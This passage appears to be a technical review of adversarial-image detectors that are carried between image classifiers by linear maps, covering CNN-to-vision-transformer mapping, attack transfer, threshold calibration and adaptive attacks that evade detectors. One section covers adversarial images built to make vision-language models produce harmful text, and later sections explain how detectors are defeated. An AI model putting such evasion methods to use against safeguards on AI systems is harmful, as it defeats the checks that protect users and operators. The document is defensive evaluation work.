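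Matching accuracies don't mean that the network gets the same images wrong, though. Suppose the reference network correctly labels 39 out of 100 of its own attacked images, and also gets 39 right from the mapped embeddings. The two sets of 39 could have no images in common. Reporting how often the two labels for an image agree, including when both are wrong, would be more informative. It would also be useful to check whether clean embeddings keep their accuracy after passing through the same map, because a map fitted partly or wholly on attacked images might damage them.

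The misclassification check adds fairly little evidence about the detector, because a mapped embedding can be misclassified and still land among clean embeddings of the wrong category, where the SVM would miss it. The AUROC measures detection directly. Jamil and her co-authors ran the check only for FGSM, so its results don't cover the other three attacks.

### Replication and the nearest independent test

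No independent replication of the 2023 experiments appears to have been published as of October 2026. Jamil turned to on-off activation patterns in her 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, and its abstract doesn't mention the linear-map detector. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) draws on the same earlier work on linear maps, but is about detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a network) rather than altered images.

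The closest independent test is in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which moved a detector between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2. The test used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten categories. The detector projects the features from each of four classifier layers to a vector of 128 numbers. A small graph neural network then scores the image from the four vectors and their similarities to one another.

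To move the detector to a second classifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far froze the graph network and trained new projections for that classifier. They also trained a "rectifier", which adjusts the second classifier's vectors using the original classifier's vectors for the same image, so both classifiers have to process every image, even after training. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all datasets, classifier pairs and amounts of training data.

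| Attack | Reused without training | New projections only | Full GraphRectify | New detector from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.264 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 0.287 | 0.811 | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| APGD-style (PGD with adaptive steps) | 0.319 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.877 |
| C&W-style | 0.326 | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.835 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.840 |

These attacks were harder than those in the 2023 paper because they targeted the detector as well as the classifier, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. The C&W-style attack also had a fixed limit on how much it could change the image, unlike the original C&W attack.

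The first column supports the premise that one can't simply plug a second network into an existing detector. An AUROC of 0.299 means the detector usually scored clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

"New projections only" is the nearest equivalent to the carried detector, since it converts the second network's features for a frozen detector and doesn't need the original network afterwards. It averaged 0.819, slightly below the 0.840 for a new detector. The full method also dropped to 0.819 when Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the original network's vectors with zeros. Its advantage over a new detector therefore seems to depend on running both networks on every image, which the linear-map method avoids. However, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's projections aren't least-squares maps, because they include a nonlinear step and were trained to detect attacks rather than to match the original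 network's features.

With 1% of the training data, a new detector averaged 0.789 and the full transferred detector 0.764, but the transferred detector was ahead from 5% upward. This is some evidence against the idea that transfer helps most when attacked images are very scarce, although the projections and rectifiers here had to learn from the same few images. A linear map fitted on plentiful clean photographs would avoid that problem if it preserved the signs of an attack.

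*GraphRectify* gives another reason to doubt that larger perturbations are easier to detect. All four attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. FGSM changes every value by nearly that much, so its mean squared change should be at least as large as that of the others, yet the full method detected it least well. The detectors were trained on PGD images, so similarity to the training attack may have mattered more than size.

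## Mapping between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Jamil and colleagues mapped five ImageNet networks into ResNet-152's space. The vision transformer (ViT) should be the hardest of the five to map, because it processes images very differently from a CNN.

### From pixels to embedding in each family

A CNN slides small filters over the image, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these values and cover larger areas. ResNet-152, like ResNet-50, averages its last features over a grid of positions to get the embedding.

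A ViT cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16, the base-size version, divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers with a matrix multiplication. It then adds one extra vector, the *class token*, which belongs to no part of the image. In each of 12 layers, every vector collects information from all the others through attention. The weight that the class token gives to vector j is

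aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √m) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √m)

where q is a linear function of the class token, kⱼ is a linear function of vector j, and m is their length. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner in the first layer. After the last layer, the class token is the embedding, and the other vectors play no part in the classification.

Averaging and attention can summarise the same feature differently. Suppose a feature has the value 4 wherever it appears and 0 elsewhere, in an image with four positions. If it appears at one, two, three or four positions, the average is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the attention score q · kⱼ / √m is 3 where the feature appears and 0 elsewhere, the attention-weighted average is 3.48, 3.81, 3.93 or 4. No straight line passes through all four pairs of values, so a linear map between the two summaries would have some error.

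### Why the final vectors can still be linearly related

Both networks end by multiplying the embedding by a classification matrix. Training therefore pushes each network towards embeddings in which flat boundaries separate the same 1,000 categories, even if earlier layers contain nonlinear relations. Category information should then be close to linear in both embeddings.

For a ViT of this size, the algebra goes further than it did for the CNNs. Roeder's theorem needs more categories than embedding dimensions, a condition that ViT-B/16 meets with 1,000 categories and 768 dimensions. Subtract the row for one category from the other 999 rows of each classification matrix, and call the results Dᵥ for the ViT and Dᵣ for ResNet-152. If the two networks gave identical probabilities for every image, then, leaving out constants, Dᵥ fᵥ(x) = Dᵣ fᵣ(x), and so

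fᵥ(x) = (Dᵥᵀ Dᵥ)⁻¹ Dᵥᵀ Dᵣ fᵣ(x)

as long as the columns of Dᵥ are independent. The ViT's embedding would be an exact linear function of ResNet-152's, and a builder could compute the map without any images. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* mentions this option of calculating a map from the weights of the two final layers.

The reverse map, from the ViT to ResNet-152, has no such guarantee, because its rank is at most 768 and ResNet-152's embedding has 2,048 dimensions. Separately trained networks also disagree on many images, especially when each receives an image made to fool it. The argument from rank is therefore only a reason to expect that mapping into a ViT is easier than mapping out of one.

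### ResNet-152 and the ViT in both directions

Jamil and colleagues mapped the ViT into ResNet-152's space with very low mean squared error and concluded that a linear map between the two families is easy to learn. Maps into ResNet-152, including the ViT's, gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99. The team then trained an SVM on the ViT's embeddings, mapped the CNNs into that space, and described detection there as consistent with the ResNet-152 results.

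The ViT's error can be compared with those of the CNNs because all five maps have the same reference network. Its low value implies that ResNet-152's embeddings vary mostly in directions that can be predicted from the ViT's embeddings. However, an attack leaves most of an image's content unchanged, so the error along the SVM's direction w would be much more informative for detection.

The AUROCs are ambiguous too, because a map fitted on both clean and attacked pairs can give high values even if the two networks respond to attacks in unrelated ways. The control that shuffles photographs within each group is most useful here, because the similarity between the networks is least certain.

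The experiment also used only one ViT, which, like the CNNs, was trained on ImageNet labels. A ViT trained without labels, or on captions, has no 1,000-category classifier to align its embedding with ResNet-152's. Moayeri and colleagues fit good linear maps for models of both kinds, but on clean images. A good match at the final layer also doesn't imply a good match at earlier layers. U-CAN, which Mizrahi and colleagues tested on a ViT as well as on CNNs, reads intermediate layers, but it is built inside each network and so doesn't depend on a match between networks.

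### Why VGG-19 maps badly

VGG-19, a CNN, had a notably higher error than the other protected networks. Jamil and her co-authors suggest that the cause is its high-dimensional embedding, which has 4,096 numbers, and elsewhere they blame the difference in size between the two embeddings.

The difference in embedding size is a weak explanation for the difference in error. VGG-19's embedding is twice as long as ResNet-152's, and ResNet-152's is more than twice as long as ViT-B/16's. If Jamil and her co-authors used the base-size ViT, the ResNet-152 and ViT pair had the larger size ratio but the lower error.

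High dimension alone doesn't make a linear map between embeddings inaccurate. With unlimited data, giving a regression more inputs can't make its best fit worse. McNeely-White and colleagues mapped the 4,320-dimensional embeddings of PNASNet-Large to those of ResNet-v2-152 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, they fitted their map on far more images than Jamil and her co-authors did, and a high-dimensional embedding does make a map harder to fit accurately when images are scarce.

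The table gives the expected error on new images as a multiple of the noise level, calculated with the earlier formula for overfitting. The calculation assumes normally distributed inputs, no penalty and the same noise for every network.

| Length of protected embedding | 16,667 fitting images | 5,000 fitting images |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (ViT-B/16) | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 2,048 (ResNet-50) | 1.14 | 1.69 |
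| 4,096 (VGG-19) | 1.33 | 5.54 |

Overfitting would make VGG-19's error only about 17% higher than ResNet-50's if the map were fitted on a third of the validation photographs, but more than three times as high if it were fitted on 5,000. Overfitting could therefore explain the whole result only if the map was fitted on a small set. Attacked versions of the same photographs add pairs, but these are far from independent.

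Feature scale can be ruled out as an explanation because least squares fits equally well after VGG-19's embeddings are multiplied by any invertible matrix A, which includes rescaling them all by 100 or rescaling each number separately. The matrix MA⁻¹ then makes the same predictions as M did before. Scale would matter with a ridge penalty, but Jamil and her co-authors used none.

A simpler possibility is that VGG-19 is a weaker network. It is older and less accurate than the other four, and McNeely-White and his co-authors also saw the biggest losses among their least accurate networks. Its embedding may also be harder to match because it comes from a fully connected layer instead of an average over positions.

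Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. One is to refit the VGG-19 map on more and more images. If its error falls towards that of the other maps, the problem was a shortage of data. The other is to map MobileNetV2, which is about as accurate as VGG-19 on ImageNet but whose embeddings have only 1,280 dimensions. A high error there would suggest that low accuracy is the cause. Until then, anyone building a detector with a VGG network should fit the map with a ridge penalty and as many images as possible.

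### Fourier features and the limits of a linear map

Jamil and her co-authors also compared their method with features from SpectralDefense, a detector that Harder and three co-authors published in 2021. They took the Fourier transform of each embedding, fitted linear maps between the transformed embeddings of different networks, and trained an SVM as before. For an embedding z with d numbers, the transform is

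Fₖ = Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−2πi · jk / d)

where i is the square root of −1 and j runs from 0 to d − 1. Each Fₖ is a complex number with a magnitude (its distance from zero) and a phase (its angle).

Magnitudes gave low AUROCs for every attack. Phases gave higher AUROCs and worked well for maps between CNNs, but detection was worse for the map from the ViT to ResNet-152. For maps into the ViT, phases did only slightly worse than the untransformed embeddings.

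The transform is linear, but taking its magnitude or phase is not. With d = 2, the formula gives F₀ = z₀ + z₁ and F₁ = z₀ − z₁. The embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the transforms (4, 2) and (4, −2), whose magnitudes are both (4, 2). A linear detector can tell the original embeddings apart, but no detector can do so from the magnitudes alone.

Phases lose different information. A positive number has phase 0 and a negative number has phase π. If a second network's embedding is always the first network's with the second number doubled, the two embeddings have a perfect linear relation.

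| Image | First network's embedding | Its phases | Second network's embedding | Its phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, π) |

The two images have identical phases in the first network but different ones in the second, so no function of the first network's phases, even a nonlinear one, could predict the second network's phases correctly for both images. The poor result from the ViT is therefore compatible with a good linear relation between the embeddings themselves.

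It is less clear why phases worked among CNNs. One possibility is that ResNet embeddings, which are averages of non-negative values, vary fairly little around a large mean. Small changes to a complex number far from zero change its phase almost linearly. A ViT's embedding has positive and negative values, so more of its Fₖ may lie near zero, where a tiny change can shift the phase by a large angle. Training an SVM directly on the ViT's phases would be the first check. If its AUROC is also low, the phases carry too little linear evidence of an attack, and the map is not the cause of the poor detection.

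We can conclude little from the comparison about SpectralDefense as a rival detector. An image's frequencies are meaningful because neighbouring pixels are related, but the order of the numbers in an embedding is arbitrary. Reordering them, and the columns of C to match, changes the embedding's frequencies without changing the network's behaviour.

### Attacks that cross between the families

The carried detector can work even if an attack on a CNN doesn't fool a ViT, because the attacker normally makes a separate image for each network. But how often attacks transfer between the networks matters when pairing images.

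*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) took 1,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, attacked one network, and counted how often the other made a mistake. It tried FGSM, PGD and a variant with momentum, and reported whichever transferred best. On ImageNet, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.062.

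| Network attacked | Network tested | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 (larger) | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | 40.1% |
| ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | 25.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R152x4 | 24.9% |

BiT networks are CNNs trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet. Attacks transferred between the two BiT networks as poorly as from ResNet-152 to the ViT, so belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee transfer. Image resolution also matters, as attacks on a ViT-L/16 with 224-pixel-wide inputs fooled a 512-pixel version only 64.5% of the time.

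In the earlier toy case, these error rates can serve as rough estimates of q, the share of images for which the attack shifts the reference embedding. If a builder passes the protected network's attacked image through both networks, attacked images score q − 0.5. Attacks on ResNet-50 then score +0.37 with ResNet-152 as the reference, while attacks on ViT-B/16 score −0.10, so a detector with its threshold at zero would catch the ResNet-50 attacks and miss the ViT ones. The real q may be higher, since an attack can move an embedding without changing the label. Even so, giving each network an image attacked specifically against it, as Jamil et al. seem to have done, matters much more when the networks come from different families than when both are ResNets.

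DAmageNet doesn't allow that choice, so a builder who uses it should first check how often the ViT misclassifies its images.

Poor transfer is good news for detectors that compare two classifiers' labels, as Monteiro and colleagues' did, since a CNN and a ViT will often disagree about an attacked image. It gives no protection against an attacker who has both networks. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack for this case that repeatedly adds to the image a small multiple of

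sign(α₁ ∇L₁ + α₂ φ ⊙ ∇L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, α₁ and α₂ set their relative weight, and φ is a map of where the ViT's attention falls, which multiplies its gradient pixel by pixel. They tested it on a defence that picks one of the two networks at random for each image. An attack on the ViT alone should fool this defence about 63% of the time on ImageNet. The combined attack succeeded 91.8% of the time.

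Newer attacks also transfer much better between CNNs and vision transformers, without access to the second network. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) changed an image through the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and reconstructs it. They adjusted the compressed numbers to raise a CNN's loss, while randomly resizing and cropping the reconstructed image so that the attack wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions. The method produces smooth changes instead of fine noise.

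In attacks on ResNet-152, seven earlier methods also fooled ViT-B/16 between 27.7% and 66.6% of the time, and the new method fooled it 81.7% of the time. The new method enforced its pixel limit of 16/255 through a soft penalty, so some pixels may have changed by more than that. The same attack fooled three other transformers at least 94% of the time. One of them, Swin-T, restricts attention to small windows, which makes it somewhat more like a CNN. The differences among these transformers are another reason not to treat one ViT as representative of them all.

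Of the attacks made with the new method, those made on VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, transferred best and fooled ViT-B/16 93.7% of the time. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG's features are simpler and more generic. If VGG-19 behaves similarly, a network can be hard to map linearly and still be a source of highly transferable attacks.

### Do similar features predict shared weaknesses?

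Networks that compute similar features might also share weaknesses. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this on CNNs in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. They used UMAP, a nonlinear dimensionality reduction method, to build a low-dimensional space from one network's features of clean images, then projected a second network's features into it. They measured the overlap with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other. The scaled distance ranges from 0, where the sets coincide, to 1, where they barely overlap.

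Greater overlap was associated with better transfer of FGSM attacks (correlation 0.56). If the relation is linear, overlap accounts for about 31% of the variation in transfer.

The Hausdorff distance also ignores which image each point belongs to. If one network places cats at 0 and dogs at 1, and another does the reverse, the two sets of points coincide and the distance is zero. Least squares compares the two embeddings of each image, so it is a better test of whether M will work. The study included no ViTs, and the link between similar features and shared attacks could be even weaker for a CNN paired with a ViT.

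### A detector carried by a map fitted on clean inputs

The closest independent test of transferring a detector with a linear map is in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It used LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images. The adversarial images were designed to make these models produce harmful text, which is a different goal from that of attacks on classifiers. Both models process images with a ViT and pass the result to a language model, so the test doesn't cover transfer between a ViT and a CNN. But unlike the 2023 paper, it transfers a detector using a map fitted only on clean inputs.

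Huang and colleagues' detector is the average difference between the embeddings of attacked and clean inputs, taken from the last layer of the language model. It classifies an input as attacked if the input's embedding lies far enough along this direction. To transfer the detector to the second model, they reduced both models' embeddings to 2,048 dimensions with principal component analysis and fitted the map on 5,000 clean pairs of images and questions, using no attacked inputs from the second model. The table compares each model's own detector with the transferred one on three sets of harmful text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

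| Protected model | Test set | Accuracy of its own detector | Accuracy of the carried detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-rlhf | 84.4% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA | D-corpus | 94.0% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-rlhf | 99.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100.0% | 97.1% |

All six results are well above chance, so a map fitted on clean inputs can preserve some evidence of an attack. Accuracy fell sharply without the map, but stayed high when Huang and her co-authors reduced the embeddings to 256 dimensions.

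The losses in the first two rows come almost entirely from false positives. On HH-rlhf, LLaVA's own detector caught 78.2% of attacked inputs, and the detector carried over from the first model caught 77.6%. Since the test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the accuracies imply that the false positive rate rose from about 9% to 49%. On D-corpus it rose from under 1% to 58%, even though the carried-over detector caught more attacks. Much of the problem may be the threshold, which Huang and her co-authors calculated from the first model's mapped embeddings. An operator could reset it by running clean inputs through the protected model, which requires no attacked inputs.

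Huang and her co-authors also transferred their detector differently from the SVM. A difference between two embeddings is transferred by applying the map, but the weights of a flat boundary are transferred by applying the transpose of the reverse map. If the map only doubles the second coordinate, the difference (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), but the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.5). Confusing the two methods gives the wrong detector unless the map only rotates or reflects the space.

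## Testing the detector before relying on it

A detector carried from one embedding space to another by a linear map can have a high AUROC even if the map preserves nothing specific about the attack. The score might be high because the training and test sets share images, or because the attack is so conspicuous that almost any map would work. The tests below begin with quick checks for these two problems. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, come last because they take the most work.

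### Splitting by photograph

Jamil's algorithm uses three sets of photographs. An operator also needs a fourth, containing only clean photographs, to choose the threshold. The operator has to split the photographs before attacking them, so that all versions of a photograph, for both networks, end up in the same set. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) follows this rule for a detector that turns a network's activations into a graph.

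Breaking the rule can bias the AUROC in either direction. If the SVM trains on the PGD version of a photograph and is tested on the C&W version, it can classify the test image correctly partly because its thousands of weights let it memorize the photograph. If it trains on the clean version instead, memorization makes it more likely to misclassify the attacked version, which resembles an image labeled clean in training. Frames from one video, or several shots of one product, should count as a single photograph for the same reason.

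### Controls for the map

The most useful comparison is with a linear SVM trained directly on the protected network's embeddings, because the carried detector is also a single weight vector in that space. If the direct SVM has an AUROC of 0.98 and the carried detector has 0.80, the transfer is losing evidence that the embeddings contain. If both are at 0.80 and the direct SVM had plenty of training images, a better map is unlikely to help.

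In the MNIST results from Jamil and colleagues, the carried detector's accuracy stayed above 99%. For the CNN, however, it made three times as many errors as an SVM trained on the same embeddings, and for the feed-forward network it made five times as many.

The builder should then retrain the direct detector on 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 adversarial images to see how many it needs to outperform the transferred detector. If 50 are enough, the transfer only saves the work of making 50 adversarial images, and that saving hardly justifies a second network and a map.

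Comparing a map fitted only on clean photographs with one fitted on clean and attacked pairs measures how much the detector depends on attacks on the protected network. If the AUROC barely changes, the builder can add new networks without attacking them. If it falls sharply, the detector relied on the attacked pairs, and shuffling the photographs within each group will help to show whether those pairs served only as labels.

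**A random map.** Replacing M with a matrix of random numbers turns the detector into a random direction in the protected network's space. Suppose clean and attacked embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the attack shifts their average by Δ. A detector with weights v then has

AUROC = Φ(v · Δ / √(2 vᵀΣv))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and Δ has length 3.29, the best direction has an AUROC of 0.99. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically captures about 2% of the shift, so its AUROC is around 0.52, or 0.48 if it happens to point the wrong way.

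Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so the builder has to measure the baseline AUROC of random maps, using, say, 100 random matrices. An AUROC near 0 counts as much as one near 1, because reversing the sign of the score turns one into the other. Drenkow (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, detected FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks by checking how consistent a network's activations were under random projections. That method uses more than a single random direction, but its results are a good reason not to assume that random maps will fail.

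### Leaving out an attack, a size or a network

The next tests check whether the detector works on something absent from its training data. To test it on C&W, for example, the builder trains the SVM only on the other attacks. The builder must also exclude C&W images from the data used to fit the map, since fitting it on attacked pairs can give the detector information about C&W that was withheld from the SVM's training.

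A detector can perform much worse on an attack that was left out of its training data. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on ImageNet. LID, the older nearest-neighbour detector, had an AUROC of 0.981 on PGD when its training data included PGD, and 0.526 when it didn't. Leaving out FGSM while keeping PGD is an easier test because the two attacks are closely related, so it is also worth leaving out all the gradient-based attacks and testing on Square Attack.

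Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, predicted a network's penultimate embedding from its earlier layers and flagged images with a large prediction error. They tested PGD and a similar iterative attack at six values of ε from 0.01 to 0.3. Detection was slightly worse at 0.01 than at their usual 0.03, and improved as ε grew. A detector trained at one perturbation size should therefore also be tested on smaller ones, with a separate count of the attacks that still change the label. C&W has no fixed perturbation size, but varying its confidence margin κ provides a similar test.

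Every protected network gets its own map, so leaving out a network tests the choices used to build the maps. The builder uses some of the classifiers to choose the reference network, the ridge penalty and the mix of fitting images, then applies those choices unchanged to a classifier that played no part in them. A related test uses images that were made to fool a third network but also fool the protected one. An attacker without the protected network's weights would have to send images of this kind.

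### Blurred, noisy and compressed photographs

Many photographs that reach a real service are grainy, out of focus or heavily compressed. The builder should damage copies of the clean test photographs in the same ways, keep the threshold unchanged, and record the false positive rate for each type and strength of damage.

An especially informative test uses noise that adds or subtracts ε at random from each pixel value, which changes every value by as much as FGSM does but without the attack's direction. If the detector flags these noisy images as often as FGSM images, it is probably responding to noise rather than to the attack. The builder can then add damaged photographs to the clean group and retrain. This might work, because Gorbett and Blanchard's linear SVM could separate FGSM images from corrupted ones when trained to do so.

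Many services recompress uploads, so attacked test images should go through the same compression. Compression might remove the signs of an attack while the classifier still assigns the wrong label.

Yun and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on ordinary images flagged too many harmless ones after severe changes in image quality. Choosing a new threshold on clean images from each changed source brought the false positive rate to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five such cases, where the target was 5%. This works if all the images from a source are degraded in a similar way. If a source mixes good and bad photographs, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging too many harmless bad ones will miss more attacks among the good ones.

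### Choosing a threshold

The clean set kept aside at the start now supplies the threshold. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest and take the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the desired false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α at 5%, k is 950. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it triggers an alarm only in the top 50, so its chance of a false alarm is 5%.

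That figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher or lower rate. Yun and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images, tested on another 5,000 and measured a false positive rate of 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. The calibration images also have to be ones the detector wasn't trained on. Mumcu and Yilmaz set their threshold at a percentile of the errors on clean training images. A model usually fits its training images better than new ones, so a threshold chosen this way tends to be too low and cause extra false positives.

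The calibration images for the carried detector must pass through the protected network. In M. Huang and colleagues' experiments on vision-language models, most of the lost accuracy came from false positives, which suggests that reusing the reference network's threshold is risky.

### Why most alarms may be false

A test set usually has about as many attacked images as clean ones. In real use, attacks are likely to be rare, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false than in the test.

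Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate. It correctly flags 90 adversarial images, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

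In general, if a share π of images are adversarial, and the detector catches a share t of them with a false positive rate f, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector also misses more attacks. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate has an AUROC of about 0.98. To make half of its alarms real, the operator would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.03%, and the detector would then catch only about 31% of attacks.

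Testing such a low rate also takes many clean images. With Yun's rule, a 0.03% false positive rate needs at least 3,333 calibration images to give a finite threshold, and 10,000 test images would produce only about three false alarms. Whether a 5% rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A second classifier can easily check 5,000 images, but that may be too many for human reviewers.

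### Why fixed attacks are not enough

All the tests so far use attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. PGD and C&W alter an image to make the classifier mislabel it, but they don't control where the resulting embedding lies relative to the SVM's boundary.

A linear detector flags only embeddings on one side of a flat boundary. If it works on clean images, nearly all ordinary photographs, of every category, fall on the other side. These include photographs of gibbons, so an embedding can easily be classified as "gibbon" without being flagged. Security depends on whether a small change to a photograph of a panda can give it such an embedding. A fixed attack doesn't test this because it isn't designed to evade the detector.

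In the classic study of this problem, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, while others used principal component analysis, statistical tests, or blurring and randomising the input. Six did significantly worse than previously believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks for each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

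On MNIST, two of the detectors caught at least 98% of C&W images made without taking the detectors into account. Attacks that did take them into account succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, the same detectors caught 70% of ordinary attacks, but with a 40% false positive rate.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious attack on a detector often made it look much stronger than it was. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust, unless the tester has tried several good attacks.

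A later detector is closer to the carried detector because it used logits, the category scores that a classifier computes as a linear function of the embedding. It added random noise to an image and checked how the logits changed, on the theory that noise would push an attacked image back towards its true category. Its developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, then made adversarial images whose logits resembled those of ordinary photographs, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these images, even at a 5% false positive rate.

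A new detector trained on these images caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after Hosseini and colleagues adapted the attack again. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, a detector caught only 2.9%. The team concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples, which is a broad claim for experiments on one ResNet-56 and one dataset.

The result may not hold for embeddings. ResNet-152 has at least 1,048 embedding directions that don't affect its logits, so an image could have normal logits and an unusual embedding. But the carried detector reduces the whole embedding to one number, fewer than the 20 used by one of the detectors that Hosseini and colleagues defeated.

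The transferred detector has no obvious protection against an adaptive attack. Its score is a weighted sum of the embedding's components, so it is differentiable with respect to the pixels, just like the classifier's scores. Jamil and colleagues write that their AUROCs "demonstrate the robustness and generalizability" of the defence, but they report no adaptive test. In security work, robustness usually means resistance to an attacker who knows the defence, which a high AUROC on FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet can't establish.

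An adaptive test should count how often the attacker both fools the classifier and evades the detector with the same image. Suppose the classifier gets 100 clean photographs right, the attack changes the label of 95, and the detector flags 60 of those. The attack has succeeded 35 times, so the system's robust accuracy is 65%. Testers should report this figure with the detector's false positive rate at the threshold used.

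### When the attacker doesn't know the map

An attacker may have the protected network but not know which reference network and images the builder used for the fit, or the values in M. A shared detector might be safer than these past failures suggest if its weights are hard to guess.

Carlini and Wagner tested this possibility for their ten detectors. They distinguish an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but not its parameters. The third attacker can train a substitute detector and hope that images that evade it also evade the real one. Carlini and Wagner report breaking the detectors this way as well. Claude Shannon put an old rule of cryptography as "The enemy knows the system," and Hosseini and colleagues argue that a tester should likewise always assume the attacker knows the mechanism.

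Secrecy may protect the carried detector even less than it protects other detectors. If the data used to fit the map include attacked pairs, fitting it can amount to training a linear detector directly on the protected network, and different reference networks could then produce nearly the same weight vector. An attacker could approximate that vector by attacking the protected network and training a linear SVM on the results, without knowing that a reference network exists.

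A builder can check this by making several carried detectors from different reference networks and fitting images. The builder then correlates their scores on the same photographs, separately for clean and attacked ones. Comparing the angle between the detectors' weight vectors can be misleading, because the angle ignores how much each embedding coordinate varies. For example, suppose two detectors have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The weight vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92, but the detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.995.

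Low correlations would give the secrecy argument some support. Stronger evidence would come from testers who know the protected network and the method, but must build their own substitute detector with a different reference network and different photographs. If images that evade their substitute and fool the classifier still trigger the real detector, secrecy is providing some protection. The builder should repeat the test with the detector's actual reference network but a different map, because an attacker could easily guess which popular pretrained network was used. Testers should also see whatever a real attacker would see, including the detector's decision on every image if the service openly rejects flagged ones.

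### Recent detectors for a single network

Several recent detectors also use a network's internal values, but they aren't shared between networks. The table gives their results on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The datasets, networks and attack settings vary, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC on fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
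| Carried detector (Jamil and colleagues) | Mapped embedding | 0.75 to 0.99 on ImageNet | No |
| Protego (Wu and colleagues) | Features from a ViT | 0.92 to 1.00 on ImageNet | No |
| NeuroTrace (Ben Hmida and Khan) | Graph of activations and weights | 0.99 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 | No |
| Layer inconsistency (Yun and colleagues) | Disagreement between layers | 0.91 to 1.00 on ImageNet | Yes |

In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single linear layer on features from a vision transformer. Their detector is the nearest published equivalent to the direct detector recommended above as a control. They tested it with six attacks on each of three transformers. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.998 for PGD and 0.979 for C&W. Two of the 18 results, both for ViT-B/32, were 0.9245 and 0.9311, although the abstract puts every score above 0.95.

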